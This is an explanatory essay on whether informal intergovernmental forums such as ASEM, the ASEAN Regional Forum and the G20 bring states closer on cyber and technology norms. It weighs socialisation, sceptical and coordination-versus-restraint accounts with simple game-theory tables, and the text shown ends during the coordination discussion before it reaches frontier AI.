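# Do informal international dialogues bring states closer on technology norms? The evidence and what it implies for frontier AI safety

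## The forums, and how to tell whether they change anything

An informal forum is a regular meeting of governments that has no founding treaty and no power to bind its members. Leaders, ministers or officials attend, and they usually publish a text. Over the past two decades governments have used such forums to discuss computer security, flows of data across borders and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Diplomats and scholars have long disagreed about whether these meetings do any good. Some think that regular meetings slowly change what governments want. Others think that states mostly agree to what they already meant to do, which scholars call the selection problem.

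The answer matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the effort to agree on the safety of these models has gone through similar informal channels, namely summits, voluntary pledges by companies, and talks between the United States and China.

### Four kinds of forum

The Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) began with a summit in Bangkok on 1 and 2 March 1996. Singapore's prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, had argued that Europe and East Asia needed closer ties to complement those each had with the United States. The founders were the fifteen states then in the European Union, seven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), China, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission. ASEM has since enlarged five times, and its official website, ASEM InfoBoard, lists 53 partners: 30 European countries, 21 Asian ones (including Australia,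 New Zealand and Russia), the EU and the ASEAN Secretariat. Heads of state and government are meant to meet every two years, alternately in Asia and Europe, and ministers and senior officials to meet on particular subjects in between. Two groups of coordinators, one from Asia and one from the EU, keep the process going, according to Cambodia's foreign ministry in *Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM)* (2021).

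ASEM summits produce documents. At the November 2021 summit, hosted by Cambodia, leaders issued a *Chair's Statement* and two companion texts, one on recovery from Covid-19 and one on connectivity. In ASEM InfoBoard's *Multilateralism, Growth, Sustainable Development & Prosperity*, the organisers announced a fourteenth summit in Europe in 2023, but none took place that year. Lower-level meetings continue. ASEM InfoBoard's *Sustainability and Solidarity* (2026) lists a meeting of education ministers in the Philippines on 25 and 26 November 2026.

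The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), which deals with security in the Asia-Pacific, first met in Bangkok on 25 July 1994. Foreign ministers meet once a year under that year's ASEAN chair. Officials meet through the year in five work streams, including one on cyber security, which diplomats usually call the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs). The main product is a chair's statement at the end of the ministers' meeting, according to *ASEAN Regional Forum*, by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In July 2026 the ministers admitted the United Kingdom as the 28th participant, ASEAN (2026) reported. The other 27 are the eleven ASEAN states, ASEAN's ten other dialogue partners (including the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU) and six more countries, including Pakistan and North Korea.

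The founders of the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) kept it weak on purpose. Under ASEAN's 1995 concept paper, the forum would decide by consensus ("no voting will take place") and have no secretariat in the near future, though a small support unit has existed inside the ASEAN Secretariat since 2004. The paper laid out three stages: confidence-building measures, such as a list of emergency contacts, to reduce mistrust and miscalculation; then preventive diplomacy; and only eventually conflict resolution. Three decades later, the ministers still describe the ARF's work in terms of the first two.

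The G20 is a group of large economies made up of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and leaders have met since 2008. Finance officials work in one track, which has had seven technical groups and three task forces, according to Cenfri's *G20 navigator*. The leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, run the other, which has included talks on digital policy. G20 leaders and ministers can issue joint declarations or weaker statements. The digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town on 29 September 2025 produced a chair's statement, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025).

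The G20 has no charter and no permanent staff, so the country that holds the yearly presidency decides a great deal, and the next one can drop an agenda item that its predecessor promoted. The United States holds the presidency in 2026. Its officials planned to keep only the leaders' summit and the finance track (Daily Dispatch, 2025, *US eyes back to basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency*), but they later set up four working groups, on regulation, energy, new technologies and trade (South Asian Herald, 2026). They left out South Africa, a member, and invited Poland as a guest (Sunny, 2026, *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*). They also did not invite the IMF, the World Bank or the UN to the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*).

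Semi-official cyber talks have no common founding date and no fixed membership. Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are between officials speaking for their governments. Track 2 meetings are between experts from universities and institutes, and officials may attend only in a personal capacity. Track 1.5 meetings bring officials and experts together. In a typical Track 1.5 cyber dialogue, a think tank from each country acts as host, some officials attend, and nobody can commit a government to anything. Such a meeting can produce a report, recommendations or simply a better idea of how the other side thinks. The ARF has its own Track 1.5 body, the Experts and Eminent Persons group, which meets yearly and sends advice to the officials.

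Only ASEM is interregional in the strict sense that two regions meet as regions, each with its own coordinators. The ARF is a regional forum that outside powers have joined, and the G20 is a global group. They are interregional only in the loose sense that their members come from two or more regions. Findings about either are evidence on informal forums, but offer little evidence on whether dialogue between regions has benefits of its own.

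### Norms, soft law and the eleven cyber norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. Soft law means written commitments that are not legally binding. The two often go together, but states can share an expectation without writing it down, or sign commitments that none of them expects the others to follow.

Several forums borrowed their cyber norms from the United Nations. A UN Group of Governmental Experts from twenty states worked on the subject between July 2014 and June 2015, and its report contained eleven voluntary norms. Three set limits on states. A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts; it should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, in breach of international law; and it should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or use its own teams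 for attacks. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on stability, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help one another against criminal and terrorist use of information and communications technologies, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help from a state under attack, keep supply chains secure, and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

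The General Assembly welcomed the report in resolution 70/237 without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it, according to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The resolution and report did not create new law. A United Nations working group said such norms "do not replace States' obligations under international law"; they add guidance on responsible conduct.

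### Words, policy and conduct

Forums tend to judge themselves by the trust and understanding among their members. In 2003, the ASEAN Regional Forum's ministers credited it with "habits of dialogue" and a gradual growth in mutual confidence, in a list of achievements the forum still displays. In 2026, their successors again praised its contribution to understanding and trust. They may be right, but outsiders can't verify it. The 2003 list also includes the publication of defence white papers, which outsiders can verify.

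States can converge in words by accepting the same text, in policy by adopting the same domestic rules, and in conduct by behaving alike. With the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, for example, two governments converge in words if both endorse it, in policy if both order their military hackers to leave foreign power grids alone, and in conduct if the hackers do so. Convergence at one level does not guarantee convergence at another. A state may endorse the norm and break it, or may never have attacked a power grid without ever commenting on the norm.

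Words are the easiest level to observe, so people are tempted to look no further, but official statements are not always reliable even on small points of fact. According to the chair's statement of July 2026, representatives of all ARF participants attended the ministers' meeting in Manila. A day earlier, Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US, Japan FMs reaffirm denuclearization of Korean Peninsula in Philippines*, had reported that North Korea was skipping the forum for the second year running. North Korea may have sent a junior diplomat, but a reader of the official text alone would not learn that its minister stayed away. Fuller records are often missing too. In the same statement, the ministers noted that many summary reports of ARF meetings were still unfinished and set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for them.

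### Four checks on cause

Suppose that states really have moved closer. It is a separate matter whether the forum moved them, and four checks help to decide it.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. If the change came before the forum acted, that act did not cause it. Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report* notes that Politico hailed the UN's 2015 text as a breakthrough because it enshrined norms that Washington was already promoting, and that much of the wording came from earlier reports. The 2015 text therefore did not cause American support for those norms in 2016. But governments sometimes shift their position during the negotiation, months before ministers adopt anything, so the fair baseline is the position a state held when the talks opened.

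If states that never attended a forum changed in the same way and at the same time as those that did, the cause was probably wider than the forum. Every state in the ARF also sits in the General Assembly, which had already accepted the eleven norms without a vote. So when ARF ministers repeat one of those norms, their stated positions have not moved any closer together than those of the rest of the world. But a good idea can spread from a forum to states outside it, in which case the change among outsiders is partly the forum's doing. The only way I know of to tell this spillover from a common cause is to look for evidence of copying, such as officials citing the forum's text when they draft their own law.

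We learn little from a change that is easy for a government to make. Under entry criteria that the ARF adopted in 1996, a newcomer must agree to respect every decision and statement the forum has already made. That is a large change in what a government says, but it demands almost nothing, because none of those statements is binding. We learn more when a government spends money, passes a law despite domestic opposition or gives up a useful weapon. But an easy change may be enough where everyone gains from making the same choice, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

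Finally, sanctions, law, money or market pressure may explain a change that follows a dialogue. A government that rewrites its data rules after a G20 summit may want its companies to keep their customers in a large market that requires such rules. These other causes are hard to rule out because governments rarely explain their reasons candidly. A minister who has yielded to sanctions, for example, has good reason to credit a friendly dialogue instead.

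### The checks on an invented case

In a hypothetical forum of twenty states, ministers agree that each state will name an office that the others can call at any hour about a cyber incident. Three years later, the chair's list has sixteen offices on it, and the chair declares the agreement a success. All twenty states have converged in words, because they accepted the text, but only sixteen have converged in policy. Nobody will know whether they have converged in conduct until a state calls one of the offices.

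Nine of the sixteen states already ran a round-the-clock office before the ministers met and only sent in its number. Of the eleven members that had no such office at the start, seven opened one afterwards, so the forum led to seven new offices at most.

Of twenty similar states outside the forum, nine also had an office at the start, and four of the other eleven opened one during the same three years. If the members had opened offices at the same rate, four would have done so without any agreement. That leaves about three offices to attribute to the forum, and with numbers this small the gap between seven and four could easily be chance.

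Suppose four of the seven members gave the job to a desk already staffed at night for floods and earthquakes, while three hired and trained new staff. The three are better evidence of a change in priorities because they took on a new cost. Cooperating would be much harder later, if a member's own intelligence service had launched the attack and the victim called that member's office. An honest answer then would be better evidence than all sixteen entries.

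Something other than the forum may also explain a change. Suppose a development bank was paying poorer countries to set up incident-response teams, and two of the three states hired their staff with its money. The grant would explain the hiring at least as well as the ministers' agreement does. But if the officials first heard of the grant at the forum, the forum still contributed to the hiring.

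Subtracting all this in sequence, to conclude that the forum produced one office, would remove part of the bank's effect twice. The outsiders could apply for the same grants, so the comparison with them already accounts for some of that effect. The agreement may have led a few states to open an office, or to open it sooner. The list is easier to credit to the agreement, because it came afterwards, no outsider has it, and no bank or regulator would have compiled it. A shared list of numbers is useful even though it took little to produce.

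Whether the list changed conduct depends on how officials used it. If ten years pass without a call, the list may have failed, there may have been no incident worth a call, or officials may have preferred to go through their embassies. Researchers would need a record of the incidents as well as the calls to tell which explanation is right, and governments keep much of that record secret.

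## The view that dialogue changes what governments want

Some scholars think that a state may cooperate more after joining an international body because years of talking to other officials have changed what its own officials want. They call this socialisation, meaning a change in what a state does or wants that comes from taking part in a group. Most of these scholars are constructivists, who hold that shared ideas, as well as power and wealth, shape what states take their interests to be. Two more familiar explanations do not require anyone to change their mind. Other members may have rewarded or threatened the state, or membership may have strengthened one group at home at the expense of another.

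If dialogue changes what governments want, a forum with no money or powers can still matter a great deal. A government that cooperates for a reward will probably stop when the reward ends, while one that has come to agree with a policy will carry on.

### From a few states to most of them

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how norms spread, describes three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

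On this view, a norm emerges when a few people with strong opinions about proper behaviour, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Campaigners can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so they need a platform that gives them access to decision makers. This may be a charity they set up or a standing body such as the UN, and an informal forum could presumably serve as one too.

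The norm then has to reach a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. It also matters which states adopt it. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France made land mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban mattered more than support from a country that had none. Sixty states backed the ban by May of that year, and more than 120 accepted the treaty in December. Women's suffrage spread more slowly. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more in the next twenty years.

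Governments' motives for adopting a norm change at the tipping point. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from campaigners at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. During a cascade, governments adopt a norm to look legitimate to other states and their own citizens, to belong, and because leaders like others to think well of them. States that have already adopted it praise those that follow and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding material incentives or sanctions. This version of socialisation therefore includes some of the rewards and threats that a purer version would leave out.

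By the last stage, people have stopped arguing about the norm. Few now debate, for example, whether medical staff deserve protection in war. Professional training helps a norm get this far, and habit may too. Finnemore and Sikkink point to an old theory of European integration, in which officials who work together on technical tasks first find one another predictable, then trust one another, and eventually begin to identify with one another. They suggest that confidence-building measures and Track 2 talks may work the same way. This is the part of the model most relevant to informal forums, but Finnemore and Sikkink do not test it.

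The model describes past norms better than it predicts new ones. Its authors concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or can say in advance when one will. Many never do, including the norm promoted by a temperance campaign that shared many of its leaders with the suffrage campaign. The threshold of a third of states is also measured inconsistently, because the suffrage count covers states that had changed their laws, while the land mine count covers states that had declared their support. By declared support, the eleven cyber norms passed a third of states on the day the General Assembly welcomed them without a vote. But nobody outside the governments knows how many have instructed their military hackers to follow the norms.

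### What happens to the people in the room

States take part in meetings through their diplomats. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2007), a study of China's part in international institutions between 1980 and 2000, distinguishes three ways in which taking part can change behaviour: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. An invented example shows how they differ. A government that has always kept its military plans secret joins a security forum whose other members publish defence white papers, and a few years later it publishes one too.

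The state may have been mimicking the others. Its diplomats were new, did not know how the forum worked and had not decided what their country wanted on most subjects, so they began by copying everyone else, which was safest. If so, a researcher should find that the copying came early, that the state's paper followed its neighbours' chapter headings more closely than it matched their candour, and that the officials who wrote it could not fully explain its purpose.

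Social influence works on officials who would still rather keep the secrets. Each year the other members praise governments that have published and ask pointed questions of those that have not, until the embarrassment outweighs the benefit of secrecy. The pressure works only if the government values that group's opinion. If social influence caused the change, a researcher should find that the government moved when it was about to become the last holdout, that a larger or more prestigious audience had more effect, and that its internal papers focused on the country's image, with little about the merits of openness.

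Persuasion changes what officials believe. They come to think, for example, that publishing the figures makes their neighbours less afraid and so makes their own country safer. They may find the argument good, trust the person making it, or have had no firm opinion to begin with. Persuasion is harder to demonstrate, because officials' views should move towards those that prevail in the talks after they join, and those who attend most should move furthest. Policy should then change without a bribe or threat to explain it. The strongest sign would be officials arguing the forum's case inside their own government, where no foreigners are present to approve. Johnston thought some of the Chinese diplomats who handled the ARF in the 1990s had begun to do this.

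If the forum closed, the government that believed in openness would go on publishing. The one that published for the sake of its image would stop or publish less, unless some other audience cared. The one that had merely copied others might continue for years out of routine, until publishing worked against its interests. Only persuasion, then, gives much reason to expect a government to behave well when nobody is watching. This matters for attacks on another country's power grid, because governments that hack power grids try to hide it.

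Persuasion need not lead to cooperation, however. After years of talks, officials on both sides may come to share the belief that they are rivals. Changes of belief are also hard to observe, which Johnston (2001) noted as one reason many scholars of institutions had not studied them.

### Why informality might help

The case for informal meetings follows from this account of persuasion. People listen more to someone they know and like, and they tend to like people they meet often, so a small group of the same officials has an advantage over a large conference. When there are no votes, no delegate goes home having lost one, which makes it easier for a foreign ministry to defend the talks to sceptics in its own army. Consensus also makes obstruction uncomfortable, because a state that objects holds up everyone else's work instead of simply being outvoted. When a text is not binding, delegates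 have less reason to defend every detail of a national position and more freedom to think aloud. If a subject is too sensitive even for these talks, officials can pass it to a Track 2 meeting, where it matters less which government first raised it.

Much of this describes working groups better than the forums themselves, since the ARF and ASEM are both large and the ARF's ministers meet only once a year. Shaming works better with a large audience and persuasion with a small one, so no single size suits both. Close-knit groups also tend to reinforce the opinion they already hold.

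A harder problem is that officials are freest to change their minds when the subject is technical or their leaders are not paying attention. Once the subject is important enough to interest leaders, a persuaded official has much less room to act on the new belief.

### How regional groups adapt foreign norms

In the accounts so far, the norm stays the same while people's attitudes to it change. The political scientist Amitav Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), thinks this rarely happens. He argues that local leaders rework a foreign norm until it fits what their group already believes, which he calls localisation. He took the idea from historians of early Southeast Asia. Rulers there borrowed the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign because it strengthened their authority, and they kept the older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy.

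Localisation is likely when existing norms are strong but no longer adequate for new problems. It needs local advocates who are not seen as agents of foreigners, and who can link the new norm to an existing one and remove the parts of it that conflict with local practice. It also helps if adopting the norm raises the standing of the group's own traditions.

The ARF is Acharya's main example. In 1982 a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme promoted "common security", the idea that rivals should seek safety together instead of arming against each other. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe came closest to putting this idea into practice. It put binding obligations on its members' armed forces, allowed intrusive checks and treated human rights as part of security. Between 1986 and 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the foreign ministers of Canada and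 Australia each proposed something similar for the Asia-Pacific.

ASEAN's governments did not like the idea. They had kept military cooperation off ASEAN's agenda, their declared aim was to limit the role of outside powers in the region, and they preferred informal dealings to legal ones. "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia", as Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas later put it. A network of Southeast Asian think tanks, working with Western scholars, then helped recast the idea as "cooperative security". The new version kept the rejection of deterrence and the principle of talking to everyone, including rivals, but dropped the legal obligations and the link to human rights. ASEAN could now present the idea as its own, and the ARF met for the first time in 1994. But because the forum included the United States, China and Russia, ASEAN had to give up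 any hope of keeping outside powers at a distance.

In the late 1990s a second idea fared much worse. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, urged ASEAN to relax its rule against interfering in members' internal affairs so that it could address domestic problems that spread across borders. The other members agreed to little more than a few weak instruments. Acharya finds this hard to explain if power or need decides which norms spread, because the Thai proposal was closer to the policies of powerful states and responded to a severe crisis, while the United States had at first opposed the security forum. Acharya's explanation is that non-interference was ASEAN's foremost norm, which left nothing to graft the new idea on to. The comparison is useful, but it covers only two cases, and both can be read more simply as governments accepting an idea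 that gave them prestige with few drawbacks and refusing one that would have exposed their own affairs to their neighbours.

Localisation also makes agreement in words harder to interpret. The European conference and the ARF both adopted confidence-building measures, but the European measures were binding and open to inspection, while the ARF's are voluntary. According to *The Indonesian Way*, a study of Indonesian debates about ASEAN, borrowed terms and structures tend to be superficial and often hide older norms that do not match them.

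### The charge of performance

The main objection to this view is that officials can learn to speak a forum's language without believing it, and a government with hostile plans has the strongest reason to learn it well. If the forum cannot check conduct or punish breaches, such a government can offer reassurances without penalty, and these may make other governments less cautious.

Public support for a norm can be insincere even when no one is scheming. Centola and colleagues (2005) describe groups whose members publicly support norms that they break in private. In a 1932 study, members of a religious community spoke out against gambling, smoking and drinking but did all three at home. Students in five vegetarian housing cooperatives enforced food rules in public and broke them in private, and they overestimated support for the rules because they took each other's public behavior as sincere.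 Likewise, every delegation in a forum might endorse the norm against attacking power grids and believe that the others mean it, while none restrains its own hackers.

Proponents of socialisation reply that even insincere commitments become harder to abandon over time. Officials tend to repeat what they have said in public because people dislike looking inconsistent. Critics can quote their words back to them, and campaigners can use those words in arguments at home, as minorities often do with international norms. Ministries also create posts for people whose careers depend on the forum.

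Finnemore and Sikkink give an example that supports the reply and also shows its limits. The United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against them. But it kept the mines, and the consequence of departing from the norm was having to explain itself. That burden can be heavy when voters, courts or allies insist on a good explanation, but it nearly disappears when the conduct is secret.

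### What would count against the view

A single breach would not refute this view, because a norm can exist even if some states break it, and a state that hides its breach or makes excuses has acknowledged the norm. An open breach that provokes no criticism would be much stronger evidence against the view, because disapproval is how people know that a norm exists.

Persuasion can be tested in several ways. If diplomats who attended a forum for ten years think the same as colleagues in the same ministry who never went, the talks did not persuade them. Nor did the talks persuade a government that uses the forum's language abroad but its old language in internal papers, or one that returns to its old position as soon as a new delegate takes over. If concessions rise and fall with aid or threats, the aid or threats are the likelier cause. Statistical studies can test the broader claim by measuring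 whether members of a forum move closer to each other than comparable outsiders do, but they cannot show which mechanism caused the change.

This view is hard to test because norms can take decades to spread. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, so proponents can always respond to a disappointing decade by saying that more time is needed. Claims about individual officials are easier to test because a diplomat's posting lasts only a few years. If talks change minds at all, some officials should have changed theirs by the end of a posting.

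## The view that forums record what governments already want

Sceptics think governments arrive knowing what they mean to do, negotiate until the agreed text covers it, and then go home and do it. Many of these sceptics are realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests. Simmons (1998) writes in *Compliance with International Agreements* that realism was so dominant after the Second World War that few people studied whether states keep their agreements.

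### What a good record proves

By the 1990s more people were studying treaty compliance, and a group of lawyers and political scientists found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though violations are rarely punished. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of means, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They therefore recommended clearer procedures, financial and technical help, and more openness, and saw little use for penalties.

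In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that this may show only that the treaties required little change. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in a rival district that made no cuts. Both orchestras make few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

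We can't interpret the number of treaty violations without knowing what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

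By this measure some famous treaties were shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The Americans were building none at the time, and the Soviets could finish those they had started. The follow-up treaty of 1979 left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of their early cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging gases before they ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts those gases. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s demanded real sacrifices, but its members broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers under a limit of 33,000 tons each, and both weighed closer to 36,000. Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

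Two arms treaties fit the argument badly. One, signed in December 1987, abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The other, signed in July 1991, cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Both required large changes, and neither contained penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the political system behind the Soviet weapons was vanishing, so its past behaviour is a poor baseline. This explanation is stronger for 1991, when the Soviet Union had five months left, than for 1987, when the Communist Party was still in control. A change of outlook in Moscow is also the kind of cause that proponents of socialisation have in mind.

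### Why a promise is not enough

The naval treaty was an attempt to solve a restraint problem, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. A small game shows why such problems are hard. Suppose that states A and B could each hide malicious code in the other's power grid and are considering an agreement not to. In each case, a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

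| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A violates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by violating. If B violates, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by violating. A therefore gets 1 more by violating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both violate and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both complied.

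If their ministers meet and promise to comply, the numbers in the table stay the same. A still gains by violating, whether or not it believes B. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, because a state can make it without giving anything up and nothing forces the state to keep it. The Asan Forum's *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order* brings the phrase into the debate about Asian diplomacy, opening with the question of whether small Southeast Asian states really shape their region or whether their claims for its institutions are "cheap" talk. The G20's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking has the same structure, since each member gains by spying while the others hold back.

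Suppose instead that a violator suffers a penalty of 2 with probability *p*, an average loss of 2*p*. If B complies, A now gets 4 − 2*p* by violating and 3 by complying. If B violates, A gets 2 − 2*p* by violating and 1 by complying. In both cases, A does better by complying once *p* is greater than one half. At *p* = 0.6, for example, violating brings A 2.8 rather than 3 if B complies, and 0.8 rather than 1 if B violates. Each side then does better by complying whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

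A penalty can deter a violation even if it is smaller than the damage. In this game, the victim of a violation always loses 2 but the violator gains only 1, so an expected penalty slightly above 1 is enough. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties, where the punishment must be at least as large as the violator's gain, whether or not it is a fair return for the harm.

A probability of one half is hard to reach. To respond to a hidden attack on a power grid, the victim has to find the code, work out who put it there and be willing to act. If each of these is 80 per cent likely, given the one before, *p* is about 0.51, barely enough. At 75 per cent each, *p* drops to 0.42, and a state again gains from a violation.

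More ambitious agreements need stronger enforcement, because they usually make cheating more profitable. If the gain from violating rose from 1 to 1.6, *p* would have to exceed 0.8, and if it rose above 2, even certain punishment would not be enough. Downs and colleagues ran a fuller model, in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation against a cheat are enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

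Oil tankers offer a real example. Between 1954 and 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then began requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its owner about $20,000. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. It is unclear how much of this compliance was due to the penalty alone, because the new rule was also far easier to check. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, whereas hardly anyone saw ships discharging oil in mid-ocean.

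A forum without powers can have slightly more effect than the bare game suggests. If a government loses allies or trade by breaking a public promise, that loss counts as a penalty in its payoff. Governments also deal with each other for decades. If B complies until A cheats and then never complies again, A gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so a patient government would comply. But both mechanisms work only if someone notices the breach.

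### Meetings that lead to more meetings

Jones and Smith (2007) made the sceptics' case about Southeast Asia in *Making Process, Not Progress*, using three case studies to ask whether ASEAN was becoming an economic and security community, as many scholars believed. They concluded that ASEAN's norms and practices could sustain only "limited intergovernmental and bureaucratically rigid interaction". Officials meet, issue a statement and plan the next meeting, and the number of meetings grows without any government having to behave differently.

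The forums that ASEAN leads inherited many of its practices, so the same criticism applies to them. In the ASEAN Regional Forum, the consensus rule lets the member that wants least limit what every text says. But an integrated community is a high standard. A forum could fall far short of it and still prevent a misunderstanding between two navies, and studies of integration are not designed to detect that.

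Another version of the critique concerns what governments can do rather than what they want. Jones and Jenne argue that ASEAN's members are weak states whose lack of capacity limits what they can do together. If so, some governments may sincerely want to do more than they can. Penalties would then do little good, but money and training might help a lot.

### How a forum could do harm

Some critics think forums do more than waste officials' time by recording what governments already want. They think forums can also help governments avoid acting. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, describes on the Ecopolitics Podcast how an "empty institution" gives governments cover. When campaigners demand action, governments set up a body with no real powers, then point to it when the demand returns. The pressure fades even though the gap in policy remains.

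An informal forum does harm if governments choose it to avoid a binding agreement that was within reach, but it displaces nothing if the great powers would have refused any binding text. Evidence of displacement would be ministers citing the forum when they reject something stronger, or campaigns for binding rules losing support soon after the forum opens.

A forum may also weaken existing rules. Lawyers call binding commitments hard law, and they usually think of soft law as filling in its details or preparing the way for it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, show that governments also write soft law to undermine hard law they dislike. Their main case is the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government that restricts food imports for safety must base the restriction on a scientific assessment of risk, and other members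 can bring a case if it does not. The EU wanted more freedom to act before the science was settled, so it pressed for wording in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets voluntary food standards, that might influence how WTO judges read the binding rules. It had mixed success, and a WTO panel still found that its measures broke WTO rules.

The dispute changed the Codex commission more than it changed the law. For decades food scientists and industry experts had run the commission quietly, and a government that disliked a standard could ignore it. In 1995 new WTO rules gave the standards legal weight, and the commission then lost the relaxed atmosphere that advocates of informal talks value. That year the United States forced a secret ballot on growth hormones in beef, won it by 33 votes to 29, and shortly afterwards began a WTO complaint against the EU's ban on such beef. On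 one Codex committee, the number of delegates from foreign, trade and other ministries outside food safety rose from ten in 1992 to 41 in 2001.

Shaffer and Pollack do not think such conflicts are always bad, since they can make judges in one field consider concerns from another. They were more worried about the use of force, where they argue (Shaffer and Pollack 2011) that states and others used non-binding statements about a "responsibility to protect" people from their own governments to undermine long-standing binding rules, which left the law less clear. The eleven cyber norms pose a milder version of this risk. The norm on critical infrastructure repeats in a voluntary text a prohibition that already exists in international law, so an accused government could claim that the whole subject is optional. Its accusers could answer with the UN working group's statement that the norms do not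 replace legal obligations.

### Two replies

The selection problem affects treaties as well as informal forums. Downs and colleagues wrote about treaties, and most of their shallow examples are legally binding. Treaties can also stall, and *Environmental treaties are paralysed* (Kim and Bridgewater, 2025) calls for a standing process to assess whether they are still fit for purpose. The expected penalty is what matters in the restraint game, and many treaties have none. Dismissing forums for lack of enforcement therefore means dismissing those treaties too.

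Selection works differently for treaties and forum statements. Ratifying a treaty takes effort and may mean a fight in parliament, so a government has some reason to sign only what it will keep. Accepting a forum's statement takes almost no effort, so even a government that intends to break it can accept it. The sceptic should therefore expect governments to comply well with modest treaties and much less well with ambitious forum texts. If a government made a difficult change that a forum text called for, and no penalty or other cause explained it, that would be hard to reconcile with the sceptic's theory.

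The second reply is that many governments do not know what they want on a new technology. Shaffer and Pollack suggest that governments unsure of their interests may choose soft law because they can change it later. Such a government may find several options acceptable, and the draft under discussion may determine which one it comes to prefer. A study that sets its baseline on the day of signing would miss this influence.

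Downs and colleagues concede that ideas, new technology, price changes and domestic political change have together produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their practical objection is that nobody knows much about how to change a government's preferences on purpose, whereas the effect of penalties is better understood.

In the game, a change of preference could secure compliance without penalties, but only if it happens in both governments and each expects the other to comply. Suppose that years of talks convince both governments that hiding code in a foreign power grid is dangerous, because it might go off by accident and start a war. A lone violator now gets 2.5 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. If A expects B to comply, A does better by complying, with 3 against 2.5, so a promise that A believes is now enough. But if A expects B to violate,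 A still does better by violating, with 2 against 1. If the talks have convinced only A, B will violate as before, and A gets 2 if it expects this or 1 if it believes B's promise.

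## The view that forums help with coordination but not with restraint

In the last version of the power-grid game, promises became useful only because the payoffs had changed. Some scholars conclude from cases like this that whether informal forums work depends on the problem governments bring to them. A forum without powers can help a great deal with a coordination problem, where everyone gains by making the same choice and nobody gains by departing from it, but it can do little about a restraint problem.

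People who hold this view agree with the sceptics that governments follow their interests, and their argument does not depend on diplomats changing their minds. They disagree with the sceptics about how much a forum can do without penalties.

### A game that an announcement can settle

Suppose states X and Y want their computer emergency teams to send each other automatic warnings of attacks. The teams can read each other's warnings only if both use the same format. Two formats exist, standard A and standard B, and A is somewhat better.

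| | Y adopts A | Y adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **X adopts A** | X gets 3, Y gets 3 | X gets 0, Y gets 0 |
| **X adopts B** | X gets 0, Y gets 0 | X gets 2, Y gets 2 |

X does best by matching Y, whichever standard Y picks. Once both use A, neither gains by switching. The same is true of B, even though both would prefer A.

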